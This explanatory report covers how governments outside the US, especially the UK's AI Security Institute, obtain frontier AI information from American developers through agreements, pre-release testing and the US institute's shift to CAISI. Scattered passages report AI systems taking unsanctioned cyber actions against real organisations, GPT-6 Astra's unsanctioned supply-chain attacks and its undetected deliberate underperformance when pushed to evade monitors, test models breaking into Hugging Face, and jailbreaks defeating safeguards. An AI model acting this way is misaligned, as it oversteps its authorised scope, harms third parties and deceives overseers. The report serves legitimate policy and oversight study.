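# How governments outside the United States learn about frontier AI from American developers

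## Why do governments need American companies to learn about frontier AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, including models that their developers have not yet released. A few companies in the United States and China make almost all of them. Other governments have an interest in knowing what these models can do, how fast they are improving, what risks they carry and what is coming next. Most of this information is first held by foreign companies, which these governments often cannot compel to share it. What governments learn depends largely on what the developers publish, what the developers agree to show them, and what government staff can find out by testing the models.

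### Who builds the models, and where

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, attributes 50 of the notable models of 2025 to the United States, 30 to China, 5 to South Korea and 2 to Europe (one British, one French). Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) updates the count to 59 American models and 35 Chinese ones. In the earlier count, OpenAI contributed 19 models, Google 12, the Chinese company Alibaba 11 and Anthropic 7. Epoch AI, the research group that keeps the underlying list, judges a model notable if it advanced the state of the art, is historically significant or is heavily cited. The count therefore doesn't cover every model, and a notable model can be far from the frontier.

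A comparison limited to the frontier includes no European models. Epoch AI also rates models on a single scale of capability, and every model at the top of that scale from 2023 to late 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. Mistral Medium 3, which the French company Mistral released in May 2025, scored about 135. OpenAI's o3, released three weeks earlier, scored about 147, and Anthropic had reached 134 the previous October.

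Epoch AI counts 45 large-scale AI models from the EU and 42 from the UK, while the United States has more than half of the world's total and China has a quarter. Gemini models probably make up a good part of the British number, because Epoch AI lists them under both the United States and the United Kingdom. Google DeepMind, which developed them, is based in London but owned by Google.

Computing power is at least as concentrated. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated in October 2026 that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 was in the United States and about 10% in China, leaving roughly 18% for everyone else. Few figures cover Europe alone. A chart in *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, puts the EU's share below 5%. It draws on Epoch AI and on the Federal Reserve (2026), whose data stop in July 2025 and whose Chinese numbers are a lower bound. Five American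 companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A government with neither a frontier developer nor the hardware to train a comparable model cannot reproduce the knowledge at home, at least not soon.

### What there is to know

Frontier information comes in several kinds, and they get harder to obtain roughly in the order that follows.

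Governments, like anyone else, can read what developers publish, mainly research papers and system cards, which are released with models and describe their tests and risks. A system card shows a government what the company believes about its model, or at least what it chose to test and publish. Companies publish less than they used to. Stanford HAI found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their largest models. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without the training code.

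Once a model is on the market, officials can test it in their own language or on copies of their own systems, and check the claims in its system card. Thousands of other people are testing it too, so user reports, independent analyses and press coverage accumulate whether or not the company cooperates. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) makes this last point about released systems in general.

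Pre-deployment access lets an outside body test a model before the developer releases it. If the tester gets the same version as the public, it learns little that it could not have learned after release, but it learns it a few weeks earlier, and the developer may fix a flaw before anyone exploits it. Independent evaluators used to have about five weeks with a model before launch and now sometimes have as little as five days, according to an interviewee in Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

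A safeguards-off version is a copy of a model that the developer gives testers with its refusals and filters reduced to reveal its full abilities. When the public version declines to write an attack program, a tester cannot easily tell whether the model lacks the skill or a filter blocked the request. A security agency needs to know which, because it has to plan for users who get round the filters and thieves who copy the model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body founded in 2023, therefore tests models with some filters off. These results overstate what an ordinary user can do, and AISI gives this warning about its own figures in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The testing also carries risks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine cyber evaluation, with open internet access and some filters disabled, in which AI agents took sustained,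 unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations.

A tester who gets a model with every filter off still sees only the model. Internal records, such as incident logs and unpublished safety tests, show what went wrong during development and whether the company noticed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes "information asymmetries" in which developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems arose and how their models did on internal tests, while policymakers often do not. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (GovAI, September 2026), by Jacob Charnock and colleagues, notes that outside evaluators have mostly worked through external interfaces, while much of the risk depends on how a developer uses and governs its models internally. The paper recommends giving evaluators employee-like access to systems, staff and documents. The heads of frontier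 companies have recently committed to something similar.

Governments have the most trouble learning about models that a company uses but has not released, and about the company's own forecasts of what comes next. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) defines internally deployed models as those that labs use for privileged tasks, and finds no standard procedure for reporting on them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* argues that, because these models have no customers or reviewers, regulators cannot independently establish which ones exist, what they can do or how staff use them. Drug companies, the paper notes, must give the US regulator detailed trial protocols and results before and during testing. Outsiders can learn about an unreleased AI model through an accident. In July 2026 it emerged that OpenAI models under test had broken into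 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and the most capable model involved was not yet public, Axios reported. A government that knew about unreleased models could prepare for capabilities that no outsider can yet test, and a company's forecasts would add its best guess at when they will arrive.

### Six routes

Information of these kinds reaches a foreign government in six ways.

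- Voluntary supply by the company. The UK relies on this: AISI has no legal power to compel access and depends on the developers' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) stress in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. Goodwill can lapse, and Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, covered reports in September that it was about to.
- Legal duty. The EU's AI Act obliges providers of the most capable models to give information to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them.
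- The US government, which has its own testing body and its own lines to the companies, and can pass knowledge on to allies or hold it back.
- Shared international reports, among them the *International AI Safety Report* and the guidance on testing methods from a network of institutes that, as AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists them, come from nine countries, the United States included, and the EU.
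- The government's own tests of released models, for which it needs skilled staff and a budget but no special favour from the developer.
- Its own development of models. More governments now pursue "sovereign AI", meaning computing power, models or expertise under their own control, although Stanford HAI finds advanced development still concentrated in a small number of countries.

Even skilled testers cannot see a company's incident logs by testing a released model. The company could in principle share all its information voluntarily, but it decides how much to share.

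### One model, with and without an agreement

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Suppose two ministries wanted to know about it, one in a government whose institute had early access, as AISI did, and the other in a government that had no agreement.

By 2 September, the ministry without an agreement had nearly four weeks' notice that Astra might have dangerous cyber capabilities. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra met the "Critical" cyber threshold in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities. A model meets that threshold if, without human intervention, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when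 given only a high-level goal. OpenAI later concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, partly because the model had chained together browser flaws that let it run commands on a computer as soon as the browser opened a web page file. The ministry had advance notice only because OpenAI chose to give it, and it could not run any tests of its own.

The ministry with an agreement could have had test results. AISI examined Astra before its release, with the cyber filters off, in simulated exercises where no action touched the real world. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) the finding is that the model, when asked only to complete a cyber evaluation, went in for unsanctioned attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. (A supply-chain attack goes after software or services that the real target depends on.)

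On release day both ministries could read OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and start testing the public version. They learned that Astra did reach the Critical level and that it had become harder to monitor through its written reasoning. When OpenAI pushed the model to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without detection. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, was more reassuring. It reported that Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, and better at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. A ministry with only that overview would have expected fewer unsanctioned actions than before, but AISI had a result that suggested the opposite, at least in cyber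 evaluations. The two findings can both be true, since the tasks and conditions differed, but an official deciding what the model may access would want to see both.

By 3 October some of this had evened out. OpenAI had revised the card several times. On 9 September it added that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and on 22 September it corrected health scores that a misconfigured test had thrown off. AISI published its supply-chain findings on 28 September, 25 days after the release, and from then on the ministry without an agreement could read them too. It owed that to AISI's habit of publishing. Other results took longer: only on 1 December did AISI report that Astra had solved its hardest simulated company network, one with no intentionally planted way in. (AISI may not have had that result by early October either, since the same report covers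 a later model.)

Neither ministry would have learned much about how OpenAI handled Astra internally. In three general paragraphs, the system card describes encryption, monitoring of all work in which the model uses tools, and a pause for workloads that did not comply with the new safeguards. It does not give the number of those workloads or the date when staff began to use the model. An agreement to test a model does not by itself give a government access to the company's records of such details.

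### Why a few weeks matter

Cyber defenders try to fix weaknesses before attackers have an equally capable tool. Many attackers get one when a comparable open-weight model is released, because anyone can download its trained parameters and remove its safeguards. AISI found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If the more recent gap roughly holds for Astra, the 25 days between its release and AISI's publication are between an eighth and a fifth of the time defenders have. This is a rough estimate, but it suggests why a security agency would want results early, especially if the gap keeps shrinking.

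Lawmaking is too slow for 25 days to make much difference. A legislature needs to know what is coming in a year or two, which is the hardest information to get. It also has to decide at what point in a model's life a duty should begin. AISI warned in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development itself. A rule that takes effect only at release would have come too late for the Hugging Face breach. In the UK, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's report of 18 November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists gaps in regulation, including powers of access to models, safety evidence before release, controls on internal deployment and mandatory incident reports. The committee also wants stronger safeguards for irreversible releases. A release is irreversible once a developer has put a model's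 parameters online, because no later law can recall the copies.

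## What did the UK's agreements with American developers deliver from 2023 to 2025?

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it withheld from the public for fear it could find and exploit flaws in computer networks. AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), and it released its findings six days after the announcement. AISI had no legal claim to the model. It relied on mostly vague promises that companies had been making to British ministers since 2023, and on a testing team that had become good enough for the companies to want its results.

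### "Early or priority access"

The UK secured its first promise of access in May 2023, when Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. Each agreed to let a month-old task force of British officials test the company's latest models before release. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that no other country had reached such an agreement. In June, Sunak told a London technology conference that the companies would give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes".

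The two sides had negotiated that wording but not the technical details. British officials asked for the model weights, a model's trained parameters, because these would let them examine it more deeply than sending it text and reading the replies. The companies refused, because the weights were their most valuable property and other governments would ask for them if one got them. The officials then worked out that they could run their planned tests through a chat interface. They dropped the request and privately conceded that making it had been a mistake. According to TIME, they also concluded that keeping the companies friendly mattered far more than pressing them.

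If AISI tested a model on the developer's own computers, the developer's staff could watch, and some researchers worried that a company might then adjust the model to hide unsafe behaviour. Under a compromise, the companies would keep no logs of AISI's tests and would not ask individual testers to identify themselves, while the testers would type no classified information into the models. AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, explained to TIME that testers could learn whether a model could help someone with a dangerous virus by asking about a harmless one that requires the same skills. The tests still ran on company servers, so the UK presumably had to take the companies' word about the logs.

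### Bletchley and Seoul

On 2 November 2023, at the AI Safety Summit in Bletchley Park, the UK brought more governments and companies into a testing arrangement. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement of what the session agreed, lists the EU and ten countries (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the UK). The companies listed are Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. China had joined the summit's general declaration but is not listed in this statement.

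A week later, a minister told the House of Commons that the UK had secured "an agreement on Government-led testing pre-deployment of the models" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit*, 2023). The agreement's text is weaker than the minister's description. The participants "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests and agreed that tests should take place before and after a model's deployment, but no company committed to handing over a model in any form.

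The wording of the Bletchley text was also awkward for the UK in particular. It gave each government a role in ensuring that outside experts evaluated the models "developed within their countries", and American companies were developing nearly all of the frontier models. Governments planned to share the results with other countries where a model would be deployed, if they could do so "safely, securely and appropriately". Read literally, this would make the UK mostly a recipient of American test results. The text left room for a larger British role, since the participants also foresaw collaboration between governments and kept each country's responsibility to protect its own citizens. But British access seems to have owed more to the separate promises of May 2023 than to the Bletchley text.

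The summit also produced AISI, which grew out of the task force. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the government argued that it needed to understand what the models could do before it decided how to regulate them, and that this required its own experts. AISI received £100 million in public money, about ten times the budget of its American counterpart, and hired well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its first task was to have an evaluation process ready for the next generation of models, some of them due in 2024.

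By the spring of 2024, the news site Politico was reporting that AISI could not get access to some unreleased models. The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee took this up in May. *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*, in Computer Weekly, reports that the committee asked the government which models AISI had tested before release, what it had found, whether the developers had changed anything as a result, and which developers, if any, had refused access. Computer Weekly asked the responsible department a similar question and got no response. AISI gave a more positive account that month, saying that it had tested a frontier model before deployment and had seen "real engagement from the leading companies". Both accounts are consistent with AISI having tested one model in about six months.

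In the same month, 16 companies, including OpenAI, xAI, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a second summit, held in Seoul. Each promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it measures severe risks and at what point it would consider them intolerable. The UK government's announcement quoted the companies' commitment to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. The frameworks are public, so they are equally available to every government.

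The Seoul text also covers information too sensitive to publish. Under the clause reproduced in ETO AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies should share such details with "trusted actors, including their respective home governments or appointed body". For an American company, the home government is the US government. AISI could also count as a trusted actor, but the company would decide whether it did.

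### The tests of 2024

*UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* (Hersey, 2024) reported that AISI had tested 16 models by November 2024. According to TIME, at least three of them, Google's Gemini Ultra, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, were tested before their public launch. Many of the others were probably already open to public use when AISI tested them. The Gemini Ultra test was not reported until TIME learned of it from people with knowledge of the matter, two of whom said it had turned up no significant new risks.

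How much access AISI had was disputed from early on. AISI tested a near-final version of the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and passed its results to the American institute. A forum post, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, argued that AISI had probably received only the shallowest access, since Anthropic would otherwise have mentioned it. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside testers turn safety filters down or off. The post warned that testers with shallow access might miss a dangerous ability that users, who have much more time, would later bring out. Anthropic's silence is weak evidence about what access AISI had, but the worry is reasonable, and the official test reports of that autumn contain a version of it.

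Those reports came from joint exercises with the American institute, which AISI had agreed in April 2024 to cooperate with. In the first, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October. In the second, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested a version of o1, which OpenAI released on 5 December. Both reports describe the testers' time as "a limited period of access" and don't give the number of days.

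AISI's cyber tests consisted of 47 challenges, in each of which the model had to find a "flag" (usually a random string of characters) hidden in a target system. AISI kept 32 challenges private, partly to reduce the risk that a model had seen them in training. At each step, the testing software sent the model a description of the task and a record of its steps so far, the model proposed a command, and the software ran the command in an isolated virtual environment and sent back the output. The model could use a command line, Python, file editors and Ghidra, a program for reverse-engineering compiled software. Staff first tried the setup on a separate set of tasks and read the results by hand, to remove faults that might make the model look weaker than it was. In the full run, a model had ten attempts at each challenge and needed to succeed only once.

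The upgraded Claude solved 90% of the 29 challenges that AISI's experts rated at the level of a technical non-expert, compared with 82% for its predecessor. It solved 36% of the 14 challenges at the next level, that of a "cybersecurity apprentice" with one to three years of professional experience, compared with 29% for its predecessor, a difference of one challenge. None of the tested models solved the three tasks rated at practitioner level or above. On a few tasks, AISI's staff also gave the model hints or corrected a step to see how much human help it needed.

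The clearest finding concerned the safeguards. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, AISI found that public and private jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to answer requests it should refuse, could "routinely" defeat the safeguards of the version it tested. AISI published nothing on biology. The American institute published mixed results: with software tools the model slightly outperformed human experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences, but it was well behind them on laboratory protocols.

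The test of o1 shows how much results can depend on the copy that a developer supplies. The institutes received an early version that had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, and they had to adapt their software to help it recover from errors. It also lacked some of the mitigations planned for the public release. On AISI's challenges, it solved 79% at the non-expert level, below the best comparison model's 90%, and 46% at the apprentice level, equal to the best. On the American institute's 40 public challenges, it solved 45%, compared with 35% for the best comparison model. A British official could reasonably conclude that this copy of o1 was no great advance in hacking ability, but would know less about the public version. The institutes themselves warned that a version better adapted to tools might score higher.

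Both companies received the findings before release. The public got the Claude report on 19 November, four weeks after the launch. In both cases the institutes wrote that nobody should take the results to mean a model was safe or fit for release. Irving told TIME that the science of evaluation was not strong enough to rule out all risks, and that with AISI's access at the time, some of the necessary experiments could only be done inside the companies. TIME also noted that AISI often did not disclose whether companies had acted on its results, citing security and intellectual property. The Commons committee had asked for this information.

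### The written agreements of 2025

The Labour government that took office in July 2024 put its relations with the companies in writing, through memorandums of understanding. It signed the first with Anthropic in February 2025, at the same time as AISI changed "Safety" in its name to "Security". *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) reported the two together. OpenAI signed a memorandum in July, and Google DeepMind signed two in December, one with the government as a whole and one with AISI on research.

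The first three agreements are short texts from the UK government: *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) and *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025). *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) gives the company's description of the research agreement.

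| | Anthropic (February 2025) | OpenAI (July 2025) | Google DeepMind (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | No separate clause; existing research with AISI continues | No separate clause; the partnership with AISI may expand | "Priority technical access" for AISI; the research agreement adds access to proprietary models |
| Information on capabilities and risks | Joint research on capabilities and security risks | Possibly a new programme for sharing technical information | Exchange on capabilities, security risks, economic effects and "indicators of accelerating AI progress" |
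| Data | Usage data from Anthropic's Economic Index | None specified | The research agreement includes sharing of data and ideas |
| What the UK opens up | Work on online public services; links to start-ups, universities and research data | Uses across government, including justice and defence; a possible role in AI Growth Zones | A possible "Gemini for Government" offer; work on schools, automated laboratories and scientific datasets |
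| Purchases | No effect on future procurement decisions | No effect on future procurement decisions | No advantage or disadvantage in procurement; no financial commitments |
| Legal force | Voluntary, not binding | Voluntary, not binding | Government-wide agreement voluntary, not binding, active for 36 months |

Google DeepMind makes the firmest promise about models, but its wording, "priority technical access", is close to Sunak's phrase of June 2023. The published memorandums do not specify how many weeks before release AISI should get a model, or whether the model should come with its filters off. AISI and the companies may have settled these details elsewhere.

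The information clauses differ more. Anthropic's Economic Index, which the company publishes regardless of the agreement, records how people use its models at work. This helps a government follow AI's effect on jobs but gives little indication of what the next model will be able to do. OpenAI's clause is broader because it covers sharing knowledge of capabilities and risks "across government" and not only with AISI, but everything in it is qualified by "may include". Google DeepMind's "indicators of accelerating AI progress" come closest to a developer's own evidence of how fast AI is advancing, though the company decides whether AISI gets internal measurements or mostly conversation. The research agreement adds joint work on monitoring models' written reasoning, the emotional effects of AI on users, and simulations of economically useful tasks.

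The UK pays nothing in return and does not commit to buying anything. The companies get a close working relationship with a government that is looking for places to use their products. They can also leave, and no clause covers what happens if a developer stops supplying models to AISI. This gap mattered in September 2026, when that supply came into doubt.

### What the access allowed the UK to publish

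During 2025 AISI also worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on their safeguards. Its specialists looked for ways past the filters and reported them so that the companies could fix the weaknesses. This work depends on cooperation more than a capability test does, because an outsider who finds a weakness in a released model cannot fix it.

Most of AISI's results stayed out of public view. For two years it had "primarily shared our results within government channels and with AI companies", as it wrote in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The report in question appeared in December 2025. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* pools two years of tests on more than 30 systems, released up to October 2025, and its main numbers are these:

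- **Cyber.** Models completed apprentice-level tasks half of the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024. In 2025 AISI tested the first model that could complete expert-level tasks, which typically call for more than ten years of experience. The length of the cyber tasks that models could do unaided was doubling about every eight months, and AISI gives this as an upper bound, so the true doubling time may be shorter.
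- **Software.** Models succeeded at more than 40% of tasks that take a person an hour, against less than 5% in late 2023.
- **Biology.** Models beat PhD-level experts by up to 60% on open-ended questions. Non-experts with access to frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet (the confidence interval runs from 2.8 to 7.9).
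- **Loss of control.** Success on tests of skills that a model would need to copy itself rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. AISI had no evidence of models trying this of their own accord.
- **Safeguards.** AISI found weaknesses in every system it tested, but some had become much harder to exploit. Between two models released six months apart, the expert effort needed for a jailbreak differed by a factor of 40.

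The trends are informative because AISI could run the same private tests on competing companies' models over two years, which a developer writing a system card could not do. It is harder to say how much of this required early access. AISI pools its results and does not set out to compare developers, so readers cannot separate what it learned before release from what it learned afterwards. Most of the capability trends would probably look much the same if AISI had tested every model a month after launch. A country with no agreement could produce similar charts if it had the staff and the tests. However, AISI's staff were unusual. In *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), the government called its testing team the largest in any government-backed AI body.

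### Oversight and investment in the same documents

Critics objected to the agreements. When OpenAI signed, Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* called the terms nebulous and suggested that officials who come to depend on a company's tools will be more inclined to favour it in policy. DESIblitz (2025) reported that critics had called a deal with Google earlier that month "dangerously naive" because it could make the public sector too reliant on private firms and politicians less able to regulate them. *Code Dependency* (Shearer and Davies, 2026) argues more broadly that Labour's approach to AI risks entrenching the large technology companies at the expense of public benefit.

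Critics could point to later events. The department that signed the memorandum with Anthropic afterwards chose the company to help build an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website. AISI, which tests Anthropic's models, is part of the same department. In its press release announcing the Google DeepMind agreement, the UK government (2025) also said that a technology pact with the United States had helped to secure more than £24.25 billion of private investment in November alone.

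The government has answered critics mainly by pointing to the terms of the memorandums, which are voluntary and leave procurement decisions open. The one with Google DeepMind also rules out any advantage for the company in future competitions. On whether testing should be compulsory, the junior minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament in October 2025 that AISI already tested models before and after release "in voluntary collaboration with leading AI developers", and had tested more than 30, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). This answers the charge that the arrangement produces nothing, but not the charge of dependence on the companies. AISI's chief scientist had partly conceded the charge of dependence in January, when he told TIME that the institute wanted to preserve its relationships with the companies and that this was hard to avoid in a purely voluntary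 system.

There is little sign that AISI softened its published findings. In November 2024 it reported that jailbreaks routinely defeated Claude's safeguards, and Anthropic still signed the memorandum three months later. But the Trends Report, published a week after the Google DeepMind agreement, does not rank developers by the strength of their safeguards, and AISI often keeps individual results private. There are good security reasons for that, but people outside the government and the companies would struggle to find out if commercial interests ever influenced what AISI withheld.

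## What changed for allies when the US AI Safety Institute became CAISI?

The US government, which was testing some of the same models, was another possible source of information for the UK in 2024. A government with its own testers can publish their findings, test a model jointly with an ally, explain its methods so that the ally can run comparable tests, or share results privately. The US AI Safety Institute, a small body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published results, tested models with the UK and shared its methods. In June 2025 the Commerce Department, which includes NIST, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI reached agreements with more companies than the institute had, but by late 2026 it had stopped publishing its assessments of models. It is harder to tell whether allied governments also learn less,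 because private exchanges leave little public record.

### The arrangement of 2024

The American and British institutes agreed to work together on 1 April 2024. According to the UK government's summary of the agreement, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), they intended to build a common approach to evaluating models, carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model and look into exchanging staff. They also intended to share information "across the breadth of their activities", as far as national laws and contracts allowed. The exception for contracts matters because developers supply unreleased models on agreed terms. If a company's terms with the American institute ruled out passing results abroad, the UK would have no claim to them.

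The American institute secured its own access that August through memorandums of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, these set out how the institute would get major new models from both companies before and after release, and it planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies "in close collaboration" with its British partner. The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 that autumn went beyond the April agreement, because neither model was public when the testers got it.

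Other allies worked with the US institute through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which the US government launched in San Francisco in November 2024. NIST's fact sheet on the launch lists ten members (Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US), with the US as the first chair. In the network's 2024 mission statement, members planned to work on common testing methods, which might include joint tests and sharing results from domestic evaluations "as appropriate", but they took on no duty to share anything.

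The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the network's first joint test, a modest exercise in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same public benchmarks on Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, and met weekly to discuss their work. On a set of grade-school maths problems, the model first scored 89.9% in Singapore's test and 96.4% in the US test. The institutes shared their code and output logs, and found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's answers and extracted the final answers differently. After the fix, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2%. On a reading-comprehension test, the model scored 82.7 in the US test and 73.3 in the UK test. The Americans had written more detailed instructions and had the model reason step by step, while the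 British had deliberately kept their instructions basic.

So two competent institutes can get results more than nine points apart from the same model on the same test. An ally that receives an American score without the method behind it can make little use of the score, and can't tell whether its own tests of a later model are comparable. The other kinds of information an ally could get from Washington are also hard to use without shared methods.

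### A new mission

When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the change on 3 June 2025, he complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) keeps much of the institute's work, including voluntary agreements with developers and testing for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It adds assessments of "adversary AI systems" and directs CAISI to work with the intelligence agencies, among others, on evaluations.

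The statement calls for CAISI to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and for American "dominance" of international AI standards. It contains no item on working with allied institutes.

This gives CAISI a conflict of interest, at least on paper. Evidence that an American model is dangerous is also evidence for regulating it, and CAISI now has instructions to resist some of that regulation. The EU seems most likely to miss out on findings because it has a law covering these models, while the UK has no comparable law. All of this is an inference from the mission list, though, and there is no public case of CAISI withholding a finding from an ally for this reason.

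### Joint tests without the Americans

The US stopped appearing in the network's joint tests before the institute changed its name. The second exercise, on whether models follow safety rules in different languages, was published on 10 February 2025. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists Singapore, Japan and the UK as leaders, along with six other participants. Of the network's ten members, only the US is missing. The same nine took part in the third exercise, published that July, which covered AI agents and risks such as fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyberattacks, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. The institute's new mission is unlikely to be the cause, because the US was already missing in February. The change of administration in January is a more plausible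 cause, but the American institute could also have been short of staff or uninterested in the topic.

The UK and US institutes also seem to have published no joint report on an unreleased model since the one on o1, though they may have kept testing together privately.

The US stayed in the network. It sent a representative to a directors' meeting in July 2025, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, and CAISI hosted the members in San Diego that December. There the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The British institute, the American institute and the network all dropped "safety" from their names within a year.

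The network's shared evaluation methods survived these changes fairly well. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists what the members agreed on in San Diego. Evaluators should report their methods in enough detail for others to repeat the test, state how uncertain the results are, and check for faults, for instance by reading transcripts of what the model did. They should also decide whether to measure a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use. That distinction more or less accounts for the gap between the American and British scores in 2024. NIST (2026) noted in February that this consensus reflected much of CAISI's own work, including its draft guidance on automated benchmarks, and added that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. The members later met in Seoul, and in July they published the *NAAIMES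 Best Practice Document* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), which still lists the US as a member.

The San Diego meeting did not settle what information evaluators should share, because a full test report can help someone reproduce a dangerous capability. The allies therefore have American help in deciding how to write up their evaluations, but no assurance that they will receive reports on American evaluations.

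### More access, and then no more reports

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit its new directives, and a spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were "ongoing" (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives the most detailed account of this access. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading, still-unreleased models. Developers frequently supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Staff from across the government could take part, and the agreements supported testing in classified settings.

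Four weeks later, on 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that gave much of the work on cyber risks to other agencies. It directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of advanced models. The following week, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government implemented the order. The story, summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, relied on unnamed sources, who expected CAISI to continue its evaluations internally. Some officials thought the order had given a new group the job CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman replied only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

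Later evidence has firmly established that CAISI stopped publishing its reports. On 30 June, Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish again, in a letter reproduced in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). In November, the Associated Press reported as fact that the centre had stopped publishing its research, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The Journal's anonymous sources are still the only evidence of who gave the instruction and whether they meant it to be temporary.

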